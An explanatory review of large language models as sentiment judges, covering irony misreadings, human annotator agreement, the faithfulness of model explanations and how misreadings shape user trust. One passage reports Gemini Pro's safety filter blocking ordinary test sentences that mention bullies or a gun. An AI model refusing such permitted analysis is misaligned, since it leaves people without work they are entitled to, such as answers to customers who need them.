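# Trust and interpretability of language models' sentiment judgements

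## What a sentiment judgement is, and what it means to trust or explain one

Sentiment analysis is the automatic identification of the feelings and opinions that people express in text. Companies run it on product reviews and customer messages, and researchers run it on survey answers and social media posts. For a long time, small programs built only for this task did the work. Many people now use a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose system of the kind behind ChatGPT that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. An LLM will label a review on request and also give a reason for the label in fluent sentences. Whether people should trust the label is a separate question from whether the reason has anything to do with how the model produced it.

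Sentiment analysis produces sentiment judgements, which are labels or scores for the feeling or opinion in a text. The simplest label is polarity, which is positive, negative or neutral. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adds intensity (how strong the sentiment is) and target (what it is about). A hotel guest who found the bed awful and the breakfast superb has opinions about two targets, and a single polarity for the whole review cannot record both. Other systems return a number. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of an AI-driven influence campaign, had a model rate news excerpts from 1 to 5. The meaning of a number depends heavily on how the ends of the scale are defined, even though a number looks more exact than a label. A scale from "unhappy" to "happy", for example, measures the guest's mood, which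 may have little to do with their opinion of the hotel.

*Emo-Jev* (Zhang and Yu, 2026) combines polarity and intensity with simple arithmetic. A model gives the probability *u* that the text expresses any evaluation, and the probability *b* that the evaluation, if there is one, is positive. The probability of neutral is then 1 − *u*, of positive *ub*, and of negative *u*(1 − *b*). With *u* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, the text comes out 10% neutral, 18% positive and 72% negative. Further questions about strength are used to split the positive and negative shares into mild and strong. This method lets a person see which part of a judgement went wrong, but on both sentiment datasets that Zhang and Yu tried, it did worse than asking the model for the label directly.

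### From word lists to prompts

The oldest method uses a list of positive and negative words, and a program counts which kind occurs more often. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, in *Thumbs up?* (2002), asked two computer science students to write such lists for movie reviews and tested them on 700 positive and 700 negative reviews. One list got 58% right and the other 64%, where guessing gets 50%. The first list, with words like "dazzling" and "hideous", produced a tie on three reviews out of four, mostly because none of its words appeared. The researchers then made a third list after looking at word counts in the reviews. It got 69% right and included items that few people would think of unaided, such as the question mark (negative) and "still" (positive).

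In the same year, Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* replaced the hand-picked list with a statistic, the strength of a phrase's association with the word "excellent" minus the strength of its association with "poor". A review counted as a recommendation if its phrases averaged above zero. This method classified 74% of reviews correctly overall, ranging from 84% for cars to 66% for movies.

A trained classifier learns a weight for each word from correctly labelled texts, so it needs no word list. The best classifier that Pang and colleagues built reached 82.9% accuracy using only the presence or absence of 16,165 words. They also pointed out that sentences like "How could anyone sit through this movie?" are hard for such methods, because the sentence is damning but no single word in it is obviously negative.

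*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) notes that word lists ignore context but let anyone look up what each word added to the score. Developers gave up that transparency when they moved to transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, which represent each word using the words around it. At first, developers took a transformer trained on general text and trained it further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. With an LLM, they can skip the examples and just write an instruction, or prompt, which researchers call zero-shot use.

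Prompting hasn't fully replaced fine-tuning. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that fine-tuned models outperformed prompted ones on Turkish texts with three polarity labels. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on four emotions in ten social media datasets, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives every label equal weight. On average, the three best zero-shot systems scored about one point below a classifier fine-tuned on each dataset. On individual datasets, either approach could win by as much as 22 points. The survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) notes that the case for prompting is strongest where labelled examples are scarce. Most people who want to sort a pile of messages have few labelled examples.

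### One judgement, step by step

Buscemi and Proverbio (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis*, wrote twenty short texts meant to be hard to judge and had 62 volunteers rate them as a check on the models. One text was "Great idea to go to Thailand in the monsoon season".

The volunteers took this as ironic. Nothing in the wording forces them to. "Great" is praise, and the rest is neutral. The reader has to bring the knowledge that the monsoon means months of heavy rain and that most people on holiday would rather stay dry. The plan is therefore a poor one, the writer presumably knows it, and somebody who calls an obviously poor plan a great idea usually means the opposite. This is an inference about a person's attitude, and it can fail. A traveller who likes cheap rooms and empty temples could write the same words and mean them. Since the researchers made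 the sentence up, there is no traveller to ask, and the only standard is what most readers understand. A misreading, then, is a judgement that conflicts with what the writer meant or, where nobody knows that, with what most readers take from the text. (Some of the models did misread this one.)

Suppose a program sends an LLM the instruction "Is the sentiment of this text positive, negative or neutral? Answer with one word", followed by the monsoon sentence.

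Software first cuts the instruction and the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network transforms these numbers through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. The numbers it computes between input and output are called activations. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other positions in the text into each position, and a small network then transforms the result. In most current chat models attention runs only backwards, so the activations at "monsoon" can draw on "Great" and "Thailand", but not the reverse. If the model registers the clash between the praise and the rain, it can only do so late in the sentence or after it. No programmer wrote a step that checks for irony, and the activations aren't labelled with what they represent.

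At the last position, the model converts its activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose "positive" gets 0.45, "negative" 0.36, "neutral" 0.09, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. A setting called temperature governs how the program picks one. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same sentence would come back as "negative" in about 36 runs out of 100. *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (2026), a study of open-ended survey answers, uses a typical setup of temperature 0, a limit of five tokens, and a program that matches the reply against a list of allowed labels. Replies that match none of the labels have become rare. Piccolo and colleagues got 9 of them from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in 50,532 requests.

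In the invented case, the user sees "positive" and can't tell that "negative" came close. Label scoring shows this. The developer takes the probability of each permitted label as the next piece of text and divides it by the sum of those probabilities, which here gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Decision models, several of which came out in September and October 2026, return a probability for each option directly. OpenAI put its own on general release that October (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Such a probability can serve as the model's confidence, its estimated chance of being right. A confidence of 0.50 is a good reason to look at the text again, but it doesn't show what led the model to favour the label. Only a test can establish whether labels with that confidence are right half the time.

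People who want to know why a model made a sentiment judgement often ask the model. Buscemi and Proverbio asked for a rating first and an explanation second. An LLM produces its tokens one after another, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the rating. Reasoning that comes first can influence the rating, but asking for it doesn't reliably produce better labels. When Zhang and Yu tried this with five current LLMs on eight datasets for sentiment, emotion, sarcasm and humour, scores rose in 17 of the 40 comparisons and fell in 23.

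### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust in machines comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. For example, a manager at a travel company might have an LLM sort incoming messages so that angry customers get a phone call the same day. The manager needs to trust the LLM to help keep those customers, because the manager doesn't read the messages and could lose business if the LLM labels an angry one "positive".

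Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because other things also affect it, such as workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own ability. The manager may rely on labels that seem fairly poor because five thousand messages arrive each day. A colleague who trusts the system may still read the messages if only ten came in. Usage logs therefore measure reliance and are weak evidence about trust.

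Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. Lee and See use the term to mean the automation's actual capability. Trust can stay the same while trustworthiness changes, for instance when a provider updates a model without telling anyone.

Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's capability. Suppose a system correctly labels 95 in 100 plain complaints but only 60 in 100 ironic ones. A manager with calibrated trust acts on the labels for plain messages and has somebody read those that may be ironic, such as praise for a cancelled flight. Overtrust would lead the manager to stop checking the "positive" folder, so "Lovely, another night on the airport floor" would never get an answer. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, would lead the manager to scrap the system after one embarrassing mistake and go back to sorting thousands of plain complaints by hand. Lee and See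 cite more serious, real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

A manager who knows a model's average accuracy and treats every label as 90% reliable will trust the labels on plain messages slightly too little and those on ironic messages far too much. The manager's trust lacks what Lee and See call "specificity", which means that trust attaches to a particular function or situation instead of the system as a whole. Specificity seems to merit the most attention for sentiment, because a nuanced input (a text whose sentiment depends on irony, mixed feelings, negation or outside knowledge) looks much like any other text until somebody reads it.

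Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: the system's track record, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A track record of 95 correct labels in 100 doesn't show the manager which five to doubt. Knowing how the system arrived at a label might, which is why people hope explanations will help.

### Right labels and true reasons

Accuracy is the share of labels that are right, and anyone with a set of correctly labelled texts can measure it without knowing how the model works. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can learn why the model gave the label it did. An explanation is supposed to provide that reason, and it can be good in two different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that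 produced the model's answer. They think it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a mistake that may be worst when the explanation is convincing but unfaithful.

An invented case shows how this can happen with a correct label. Suppose a model correctly labels the monsoon sentence negative and generates the explanation that the writer is being ironic, since nobody would choose to holiday in the rain. Suppose also that nearly every training text with the word "monsoon" was a complaint about floods, and that the word alone now pushes the model towards "negative". The explanation is then false, although it is exactly the reason a person would have had. Somebody who believes it will expect the model to label the next ironic message correctly, but it won't,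 unless that message happens to mention the monsoon. The model will also label a happy guest's comment, "We loved the hills in the monsoon season", as negative. Accuracy measured only on the first sentence would not reveal either failure.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model. The evidence for faithfulness therefore has to come from tests on the model itself.

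Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any such test will ever show an explanation to be perfectly faithful, because explaining involves simplifying, which loses something. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and texts. It might be faithful enough for the sentiment of movie reviews but not for answering questions, or for one group of similar texts but not another. On that view, a method's good results on plain reviews give little reason to trust its explanation of the monsoon sentence.

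## How language models misread sentiment

The monsoon sentence comes from an early test of how chat models deal with irony and mixed feelings. Buscemi and Proverbio gave their twenty texts to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Google's Gemini Pro and the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA2, all released in 2022 or 2023. Those models are several generations old, so the results don't describe the limits of current ones. But when a model and a group of people disagree about a text, it often takes some work to find out which of them misread it. The same difficulty comes up in later studies, so these results are still a good place to start.

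### Irony in early chat models

Many of the texts mix good news with bad. In one, the food was good but the waiter shot someone. In another, the food was good but the writer spent the whole night in the bathroom. The researchers prepared every text in ten languages and ran each model several times on each version. The models had to rate the writer's happiness from 1 (absolutely unhappy) to 10 (absolutely happy), and the 62 volunteers did the same in their native languages.

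On most texts, Gemini Pro and both versions of ChatGPT gave ratings close to the volunteers', but LLaMA2 did not. Its average ratings all lay between 7 and 8.5, including 7.8 for "Restaurant recommended by a friend. I won't listen to him again". Its ratings also varied less than ChatGPT's and hardly differed between languages, because it rated nearly everything at about 8. Someone who checked only for consistency would therefore have chosen LLaMA2, the worst of the four models.

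Both ChatGPT models and LLaMA2 missed the irony of the monsoon sentence, while Gemini Pro's rating fell within the range of the volunteers'. Buscemi and Proverbio doubted that Gemini Pro had recognised the irony, because it rated texts more negatively in general. That tendency would bring its ratings of ironic praise closer to people's even if it took the praise literally. For example, it was harsher than the volunteers about paying to visit a place of worship, a dinner cut short by a work emergency, and even whitewater rafting.

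A sincere version of the text, "Great idea to go to Thailand in the dry season", could separate the two explanations. A model should rate this version much higher than the original if it picked up the irony, but about the same if it merely leans negative. The sincere version is a counterfactual, a text changed in one respect to see whether the model's answer changes. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2026) describes a test with counterfactuals that flipped the sentiment of WhatsApp messages from youth health groups in Nairobi. The strongest models' interpretations were fairly stable. Smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were less stable when a message was ambiguous or its sentiment shifted.

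ChatGPT and Gemini Pro did detect the sarcasm in another text, which begins "Just a great idea" and then describes eating where the local bullies hang out. Buscemi and Proverbio think the word "just" signalled the sarcasm, based on an explanation that Gemini Pro generated. This is a guess, because the reasons a model writes may differ from what produced its rating.

The ratings also depended on the language. ChatGPT 3.5 tended to give higher ratings in German, Polish and Russian, and lower ones in French, Italian and Japanese. ChatGPT 4 instead rated Polish texts slightly below average and Chinese texts above average. Gemini Pro rated texts high in German and Chinese and low in Polish and Russian. Differences in training data or real differences between speakers could explain this, but 62 volunteers across ten languages are too few to show whether speakers really differ. The translations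 may also have contributed, because they don't all describe the same events. In the English version of one text, the writer is jaywalking when a car hits them on the way to collect their lottery winnings, but in the Italian version they are on a pedestrian crossing. In another text, a waiter shoots someone in the English version and kills them in the Portuguese version.

Sometimes Gemini Pro gave no rating. Its safety filter blocked the text about bullies in all ten Japanese runs, none of the Chinese runs, and some of the runs in the other languages. It nearly always blocked the text about the waiter because it mentions a gun. The researchers left the blocked runs out of their averages. A company that sorts customer messages couldn't ignore blocked messages so easily, since a customer who writes about a gun probably needs an answer.

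### GPT-4o and 150,000 pieces of film reviews

Twenty invented texts can show that a kind of error exists, but not how common it is. *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of sentences from film reviews and shorter phrases cut out of them. At least three people had rated each piece from 1 (completely negative) to 25 (completely positive). The researchers averaged these ratings, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and counted anything up to 0.4 as negative and anything above 0.6 as positive. Then they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label 150,030 pieces.

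| Human label | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 35,349 (82.6%) | 7,203 (16.8%) | 230 (0.5%) |
| Neutral | 14,408 (25.1%) | 39,082 (68.0%) | 3,990 (6.9%) |
| Positive | 2,505 (5.0%) | 15,601 (31.3%) | 31,661 (63.6%) |

GPT-4o's labels differed from the human raters' labels on almost 44,000 pieces, but were the opposite on only 2,735 of them. In the rest, one of the two labels was neutral. GPT-4o's label was the more negative one in about three-quarters of all the disagreements.

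Messerschmidt and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on neutral and positive pieces to their length, since many had fewer than 40 characters and gave the model little text to judge. This could explain why GPT-4o labelled so many positive pieces neutral, but not why it labelled 14,408 neutral pieces negative and only 3,990 positive.

The researchers then examined by hand some of the pieces that GPT-4o and people had given opposite labels. They kept all 230 pieces that GPT-4o had labelled positive and people had labelled negative. Of the 2,505 that GPT-4o had labelled negative and people had labelled positive, they kept the 227 that people had rated at 0.8 or higher. Two researchers read these 457 pieces and sorted them by what seemed to have caused the disagreement.

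The researchers attribute 175 of the cases to context, meaning that the sentiment depends on something outside the review. One is "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie", which people rated at 0.8 and GPT-4o labelled negative. The researchers say the judgement depends on the reader's political beliefs. A simpler explanation is that the sentence criticises governments and praises the film, so the label depends on which of them is being judged. The researchers asked the model for the sentiment of "the entire text" without specifying that the film was the target. They also told it not to infer anything from outside the text, even though they say the sentiment in these cases depends on outside context.

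In the other 282 cases, the cause was wording. People gave "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit" a score of 0.09, but GPT-4o labelled it positive. Sarcasm like this accounted for only 30 of the 457 cases, although people usually mention it first. Another 72 pieces combined positive and negative words, as in "You'll gasp appalled and laugh outraged", and 46 made a comparison. The largest group, "other", contained 103 pieces, many of them too short to judge.

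Several other examples resemble the one about governments. A reviewer wrote that a film "ends with scenes so terrifying I'm still stunned". This is high praise for a horror film, and people rated it at 0.81, but GPT-4o labelled it negative. The model may have relied on the fact that terror is usually unpleasant. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) call this sort of error polarity association bias, a stereotyped link between a word or situation and an emotion, such as between hard work and unhappiness. This explanation is plausible for the horror film, but Messerschmidt and colleagues suggest instead that people cope with disturbing films in their own ways and so judge such remarks differently. They didn't test whether changing the words would change the label, so their study can't show which explanation is right.

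### Who was wrong

In at least one of the examples, the model was probably right. People gave "Going to win any academy awards" a score of 0.81, and GPT-4o labelled it negative. The researchers suspect that the model imagined a familiar phrase that wasn't there. But English speakers rarely use "any" this way without a "not", as in "not going to win any awards". The phrase most likely lost its "not" when the makers of the dataset cut it out of a longer sentence. If so, the human raters judged only the fragment, and GPT-4o's label fits what the reviewer originally wrote.

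Messerschmidt and colleagues recorded which label they themselves agreed with in all 457 cases. They sided with GPT-4o in 203 of them, or 44.4%. Where the model had said "positive", they sided with it about 71% of the time, and where it had said "negative", about 18%. (The paper's text and tables swap the sizes of the two groups, 230 and 227, which changes these figures by a percentage point at most.)

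The researchers used different criteria to select the pieces that GPT-4o labelled positive and those it labelled negative, so the examples don't show that its positive labels deserve trust and its negative ones don't. People had been very enthusiastic about the pieces that the model labelled negative, so the human label was likely to be right. The pieces that it labelled positive included everything that people had scored at 0.4 or below, and many of the printed examples are close to that cutoff. "Shrewd feminist fairy tale", for example, had a human score of 0.39. A few examples scored 0.41, which should have made them neutral under the paper's own rule.

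The paper also concludes that GPT-4o does better with context than with wording, because the researchers agreed with it in 53% of the contextual cases and 39% of the linguistic ones. This difference comes from the mix of cases. The model had labelled most of the contextual cases positive and most of the linguistic cases negative. Among the positive labels, the researchers agreed with the model in 69.5% of contextual cases and 72.5% of linguistic ones. Among the negative labels, the figures were 17.5% and 18.5%. The model did slightly better on wording in both groups, so the data don't support the idea that context is easier for it.

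Two careful readers rejected the human label in nearly half of these cases. They could also be wrong, since neither of them wrote the reviews. But anyone who measures a model's accuracy against human labels treats those labels as correct, so it matters how far people agree on them.

### How far people agree with each other

Counting how often two people give the same label overstates their agreement, because they would sometimes match even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

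kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 reviews and agree on 70. The first calls 50 positive, 30 negative and 20 neutral. The second calls 60 positive, 20 negative and 20 neutral. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40 of the reviews. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50, or half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Researchers usually call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. These names are conventions, and whether the agreement is good enough depends on the purpose.

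The invented numbers are close to some real ones. In *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism* (2026), two people labelled 300 YouTube comments about cities and transport. They agreed on 69.7% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.53. GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels of the film reviews is about 0.56, calculated from the counts in the table above.

A model can label a high share of messages correctly and still have a kappa near zero when one label is very common. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026), a finance study, used a set of messages that was 41% negative, 7% positive and about 52% neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right about half the time and have a kappa of 0. FinBERT, a classifier for financial text, did hardly better, matching a human annotator on 53.8% of 400 messages with a kappa of 0.08. Claude Haiku, a small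 model from Anthropic, matched the annotator on 86%, with a kappa of 0.74. Like GPT-4o, it leaned negative, labelling a neutral message negative in 49 of its 56 disagreements with the annotator.

People can agree much less than the two YouTube readers did. *Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment* (Weigle, 2026) compared six people's judgements of 100 tweets and found only fair agreement. *A Battle of Opinions* (WS-DL, 2025), an earlier article written with Weigle's guidance, covers what appear to be the same tweets, which mention part of Khayelitsha, a township in South Africa. It reports kappa values from 0.20 to 0.58 for pairs of people. Agreement was better overall when people only had to decide whether a tweet was negative, but even then one pair had a kappa of 0.80 and another had 0.03, barely better than chance.

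Weigle also tested three older tools and three LLMs: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick. The LLMs reached moderate to substantial agreement with the people. Twitter-roBERTa, a much smaller transformer fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of tweets, did better. In WS-DL's published figures, its kappa with the majority vote of the six people was 0.73, and three of the six agreed with it more than with any other person. One possible explanation is that a classifier trained on many people's labels evens out individual habits, as a majority vote does. The three LLMs are open-weight models from 2025, so this result doesn't show that the strongest models of late 2026 would also do worse than Twitter-roBERTa.

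### Most disagreement is about "neutral"

Despite these low figures, people mostly don't mistake praise for complaint. In *NEPSEE* (2026), a dataset of Nepali tweets, two people labelled each sentence on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. They chose the same point for only 49.5% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.29, but 95.6% of their labels were at most one step apart, and they gave opposite polarities to just 2.4% of sentences. One annotator labelled 45% of sentences neutral, and the other 29.5%. They seem to have agreed about what the writers felt but differed over how much feeling a text needs before it stops being neutral.

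Instructions can settle part of this. The YouTube annotators had a rule to label only sentiment about cities, so "great video!" counted as neutral. A person or model without that rule would call the comment positive, and wouldn't be misreading it. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* uses AmbiSent, a dataset of deliberately difficult texts, to study how such instructions affect annotators and the level of agreement between them.

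Instructions can't remove all of the variation, because people aren't fully consistent with themselves. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) had about 15% of the tweets labeled twice, sometimes by the same person, and annotators sometimes gave the same tweet a different label the second time. For Albanian and Spanish, agreement was so low that the paper attributes it to poor work by the annotators.

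LLMs' sentiment ratings also agree better with people's when the scale is finer. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) compared LLM and human ratings of texts on several scales. For sentiment, the rank correlation was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that the model ordered the texts exactly as people did. Three-point scales gave the lowest correlations, 0.87 to 0.90. With only three points, a mildly positive text has to get the same label as either neutral or enthusiastic texts.

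How researchers handle texts that annotators disagree on affects models' scores. *NEPSEE* removed 1,704 sentences to which its two annotators had given different polarities, about a third of those both had labelled. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes many of the sentences that a model would find difficult. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) kept its disputed posts. Three annotators had agreed fully on 849 of 1,354 posts (62.7%), and the paper put the other 505 into a separate set to compare models on both. Annotators disagreed on 31% of the Facebook posts and 52% of the YouTube posts, so the same model's score could change considerably with the source of the posts.

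### Whether models err where people disagree

Much of what looks like error by a model may be ambiguity in the text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined 13 LLMs and 14 earlier studies in which people had labelled texts for various purposes. It found that disagreement between LLMs and people was concentrated in the texts on which people disagreed with each other. The LLMs also disagreed much more among themselves on those texts.

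This is good evidence that the same texts are hard for people and models, but weaker evidence that those texts have no right answer. Readers can be split over a sarcastic sentence because half of them missed the sarcasm. One film reviewer, who presumably meant something definite, wrote "The only pain you'll feel as the credits roll is your stomach grumbling". Raters gave it 0.39, which is negative. GPT-4o labelled it positive, and Messerschmidt and colleagues thought the raters were wrong.

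People seem to disagree about sarcasm as much as language models do. In *Comparing large Language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) had 33 people and eight LLM variants judge 100 texts. Both the people and the models agreed well among themselves on sentiment but poorly on sarcasm. People also rated emotional intensity higher than the models did. A company that uses such a model to find its angriest customers might therefore set the threshold too high and miss some of them, even if every polarity label is right. The models were from GPT-4's generation, so the gap may have changed since.

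Later models agree with people very well on some material. *Rating the Raters* (2026) covers 33 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for many raters and can count near misses as smaller errors. For sentiment, alpha was 0.78 among people and 0.86 among nine of the LLMs. The average kappa between an LLM and the median human rating, which also counted near misses as smaller errors, was 0.90. The raters also had to judge the comments for insults, violence and hate speech, so many of the comments were probably blunt, and the results are weak evidence about irony.

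There is little direct evidence on how well the newest models recognise irony. *Sentiment analysis benchmark*, by the consultancy AIMultiple, tested models on five tasks with tweets, one of them irony, and GPT-5.5 came first in June 2026 with an average of 80%. Its score on irony alone could be very good or very poor. The benchmark's example of an ironic tweet also contains the hashtag "#not", which marks the tweet as meaning the opposite of what it says, while the monsoon sentence has no such label. Zhang and Yu included sarcasm in their tests of current models, but their comparison of prompts with and without reasoning doesn't show how much of it the models miss.

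Agreement among models is also a poor substitute for agreement with people. *What About Emotions?* (2025) compared how people and three LLMs (GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) labelled the emotions in app reviews. Average agreement was 0.69 between pairs of people and 0.68 between pairs of LLMs, but only 0.56 to 0.62 between LLMs and people. If the LLMs had labelled like people, these figures should have been about the same, so the gap suggests that the LLMs share some tendencies that people don't have. Three out of four models missed the irony in the monsoon sentence, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

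In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), LLMs agreed with each other more than people did, and most of all on positive emotions, whereas people agreed more on negative ones. Both groups agreed less on emotions such as relief and approval, which a reader often has to work out from the writer's situation. The title of *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) states a related problem. The paper compared the whole spread of LLMs' answers with the spread of people's answers. Suppose six in ten readers find a message angry and four find it tired. A model that answers "angry" in every run gives the most common label, but someone who sees only its answers will think the message is clearly angry.

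### When the text doesn't contain the feeling

Most of these studies compare models' judgements with those of readers, because the writers can't be asked. Customer support is an exception, since many companies ask customers afterwards how satisfied they were. *From TextBlob to LLM Agents* (2026) tests 17 approaches, including 12 LLMs whose only task was to judge sentiment, against satisfaction ratings from business customers of a technical support service.

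All 12 LLMs missed the same 38% of the dissatisfied customers, who had written administrative requests without any emotional language. An invented example is "Please send the corrected invoice to the address below", from somebody who is asking for the third time and has decided to change supplier. A human reader would also call this message neutral. That label is hard to call a misreading, since the writer meant to ask for an invoice and did so. The company would be wrong, though, to assume that a customer who doesn't complain in writing is satisfied.

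The remaining errors had more to do with the models and how the developers used them. An LLM that judged sentiment alongside several other tasks labelled 69% of messages neutral. Its labels scored −0.018 against the customers' ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash, which had only the sentiment task, labelled 22% of messages neutral and scored 0.347, the best result in the study. It cost less than a hundredth as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6. Opus labelled 41% of messages neutral and found fewer of the dissatisfied customers than Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same company.

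The researchers say this last result is consistent with the "alignment tax", the idea that training a model to behave well can make it worse at other things. It is, but a model could also prefer "neutral" for other reasons. If the prompt doesn't say how annoyed a customer has to sound before the message counts as negative, the model has to set its own threshold, as the two Nepali annotators did.

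## What a misreading does to trust

A misreading lowers trust only if somebody notices it, and how far trust falls depends on what that person takes the error to mean. The manager whose LLM sorts a travel company's messages might at first expect the model to read about as well as a new employee. Then the manager finds "Lovely, another night on the airport floor" labelled "positive", and has to guess what else the model gets wrong. If the manager decides that it misses only sarcasm, somebody will start checking messages that contain praise, but if it seems bad at recognising complaints in general, the company may drop the system.

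Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, call it an expectation violation when a system behaves in a way its user did not expect. They built the E-meter, a gauge on a web page that moved towards positive or negative while people wrote about an emotional experience. It added up learned weights for 600 words and was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average. Users who already had a theory of how the meter worked lost confidence when the page showed how it had scored each word, because they focused on the flaws. Users without a theory gained confidence from the same display. How much an error damages trust therefore depends partly on what the user believed beforehand.

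### Misreadings that go unnoticed

People often miss wrong labels on unclear texts. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed participants 30 labelled sentences from descriptions of a jacket or a laptop and asked whether each label was correct. Ten sentences were easy ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), ten were difficult, and ten were impossible ("I am going to buy a new cheap one"). The researchers knew the right answers because each writer was describing one of the two products.

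Three groups of 45 people each saw eight wrong labels, so the labels were 73% accurate. The groups differed only in where the wrong labels fell.

| Sentences with the eight wrong labels | Share of labels on those ten sentences that participants accepted | Accuracy that participants estimated for all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21% | 66% |
| Difficult | 58% | 73% |
| Impossible | 67% | 78% |

In every row, only two of the ten labels were right. Participants caught nearly all the errors on easy sentences and accepted most of the other errors. Several said they had accepted the label when in doubt.

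In this experiment, participants who saw the easy errors rejected 36% of all the labels and estimated that 34% were wrong. Those who saw errors on impossible sentences rejected 14% and estimated that 22% were wrong. These figures suggest that the easy errors led to a higher estimate because people noticed more of them. People often cite the experiment as evidence that easy errors are especially harmful, but there is no sign that each one counted for more. Participants didn't know who or what had chosen the labels, so their answers are about accuracy and only indirectly about trust in a machine.

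Trust in sentiment judgements is therefore likely to stay too high for nuanced inputs. A person who skims an ambiguous message labelled "positive" will often find a way to read it as positive. Someone who misses the irony of the monsoon sentence will think the model's misreading is correct.

The way people use a system also determines which errors they see. If the manager reads only the messages labelled "negative", they can notice happy messages put there by mistake, but not angry messages labelled "positive". The manager may come to think that the model labels too many messages negative, when its most serious errors are the angry messages it labels positive.

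Drawing attention to a system's errors can lower trust in it even if the system hasn't changed. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave a system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who gave none, even when its accuracy improved. The researchers attribute this to feedback making the errors more noticeable. A button that lets employees correct a sentiment label could have the same effect, which might be good if they trusted the labels too much.

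People can also notice a misreading and excuse it. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018) tested an earlier E-meter whose gauge moved at random for each word longer than four letters, with a slow drift in one direction, regardless of what the text meant. The twelve participants believed that an algorithm was measuring the mood of their writing, and their median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". One who noticed a mismatch wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Three seemed to believe that the meter could detect how they really felt, beyond what they had written.

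Twelve people are too few for the rating to mean much, and the researchers changed the page between the first four participants. A gauge that can move only up or down will also match many writers' moods by chance. The participants' excuses for the gauge are more informative than the rating, because these people knew their own feelings better than anyone and still blamed themselves when the gauge was wrong.

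### Whether easy errors do special damage

Most people easily recognize obvious sarcasm. According to the easy-error hypothesis, a system that misses it will lose more trust than one that misses something subtle, even if the user notices both errors.

Between people, this would be a sensible way to judge. Suppose an employer thinks a new employee is equally likely to be a good or a poor reader of messages. Good readers misread obvious sarcasm 2% of the time and subtle irony 40% of the time. Poor readers misread them 20% and 70% of the time. If the employee misreads obvious sarcasm, the probability that they are a poor reader rises from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%. If they misread subtle irony, it rises only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40), or about 64%.

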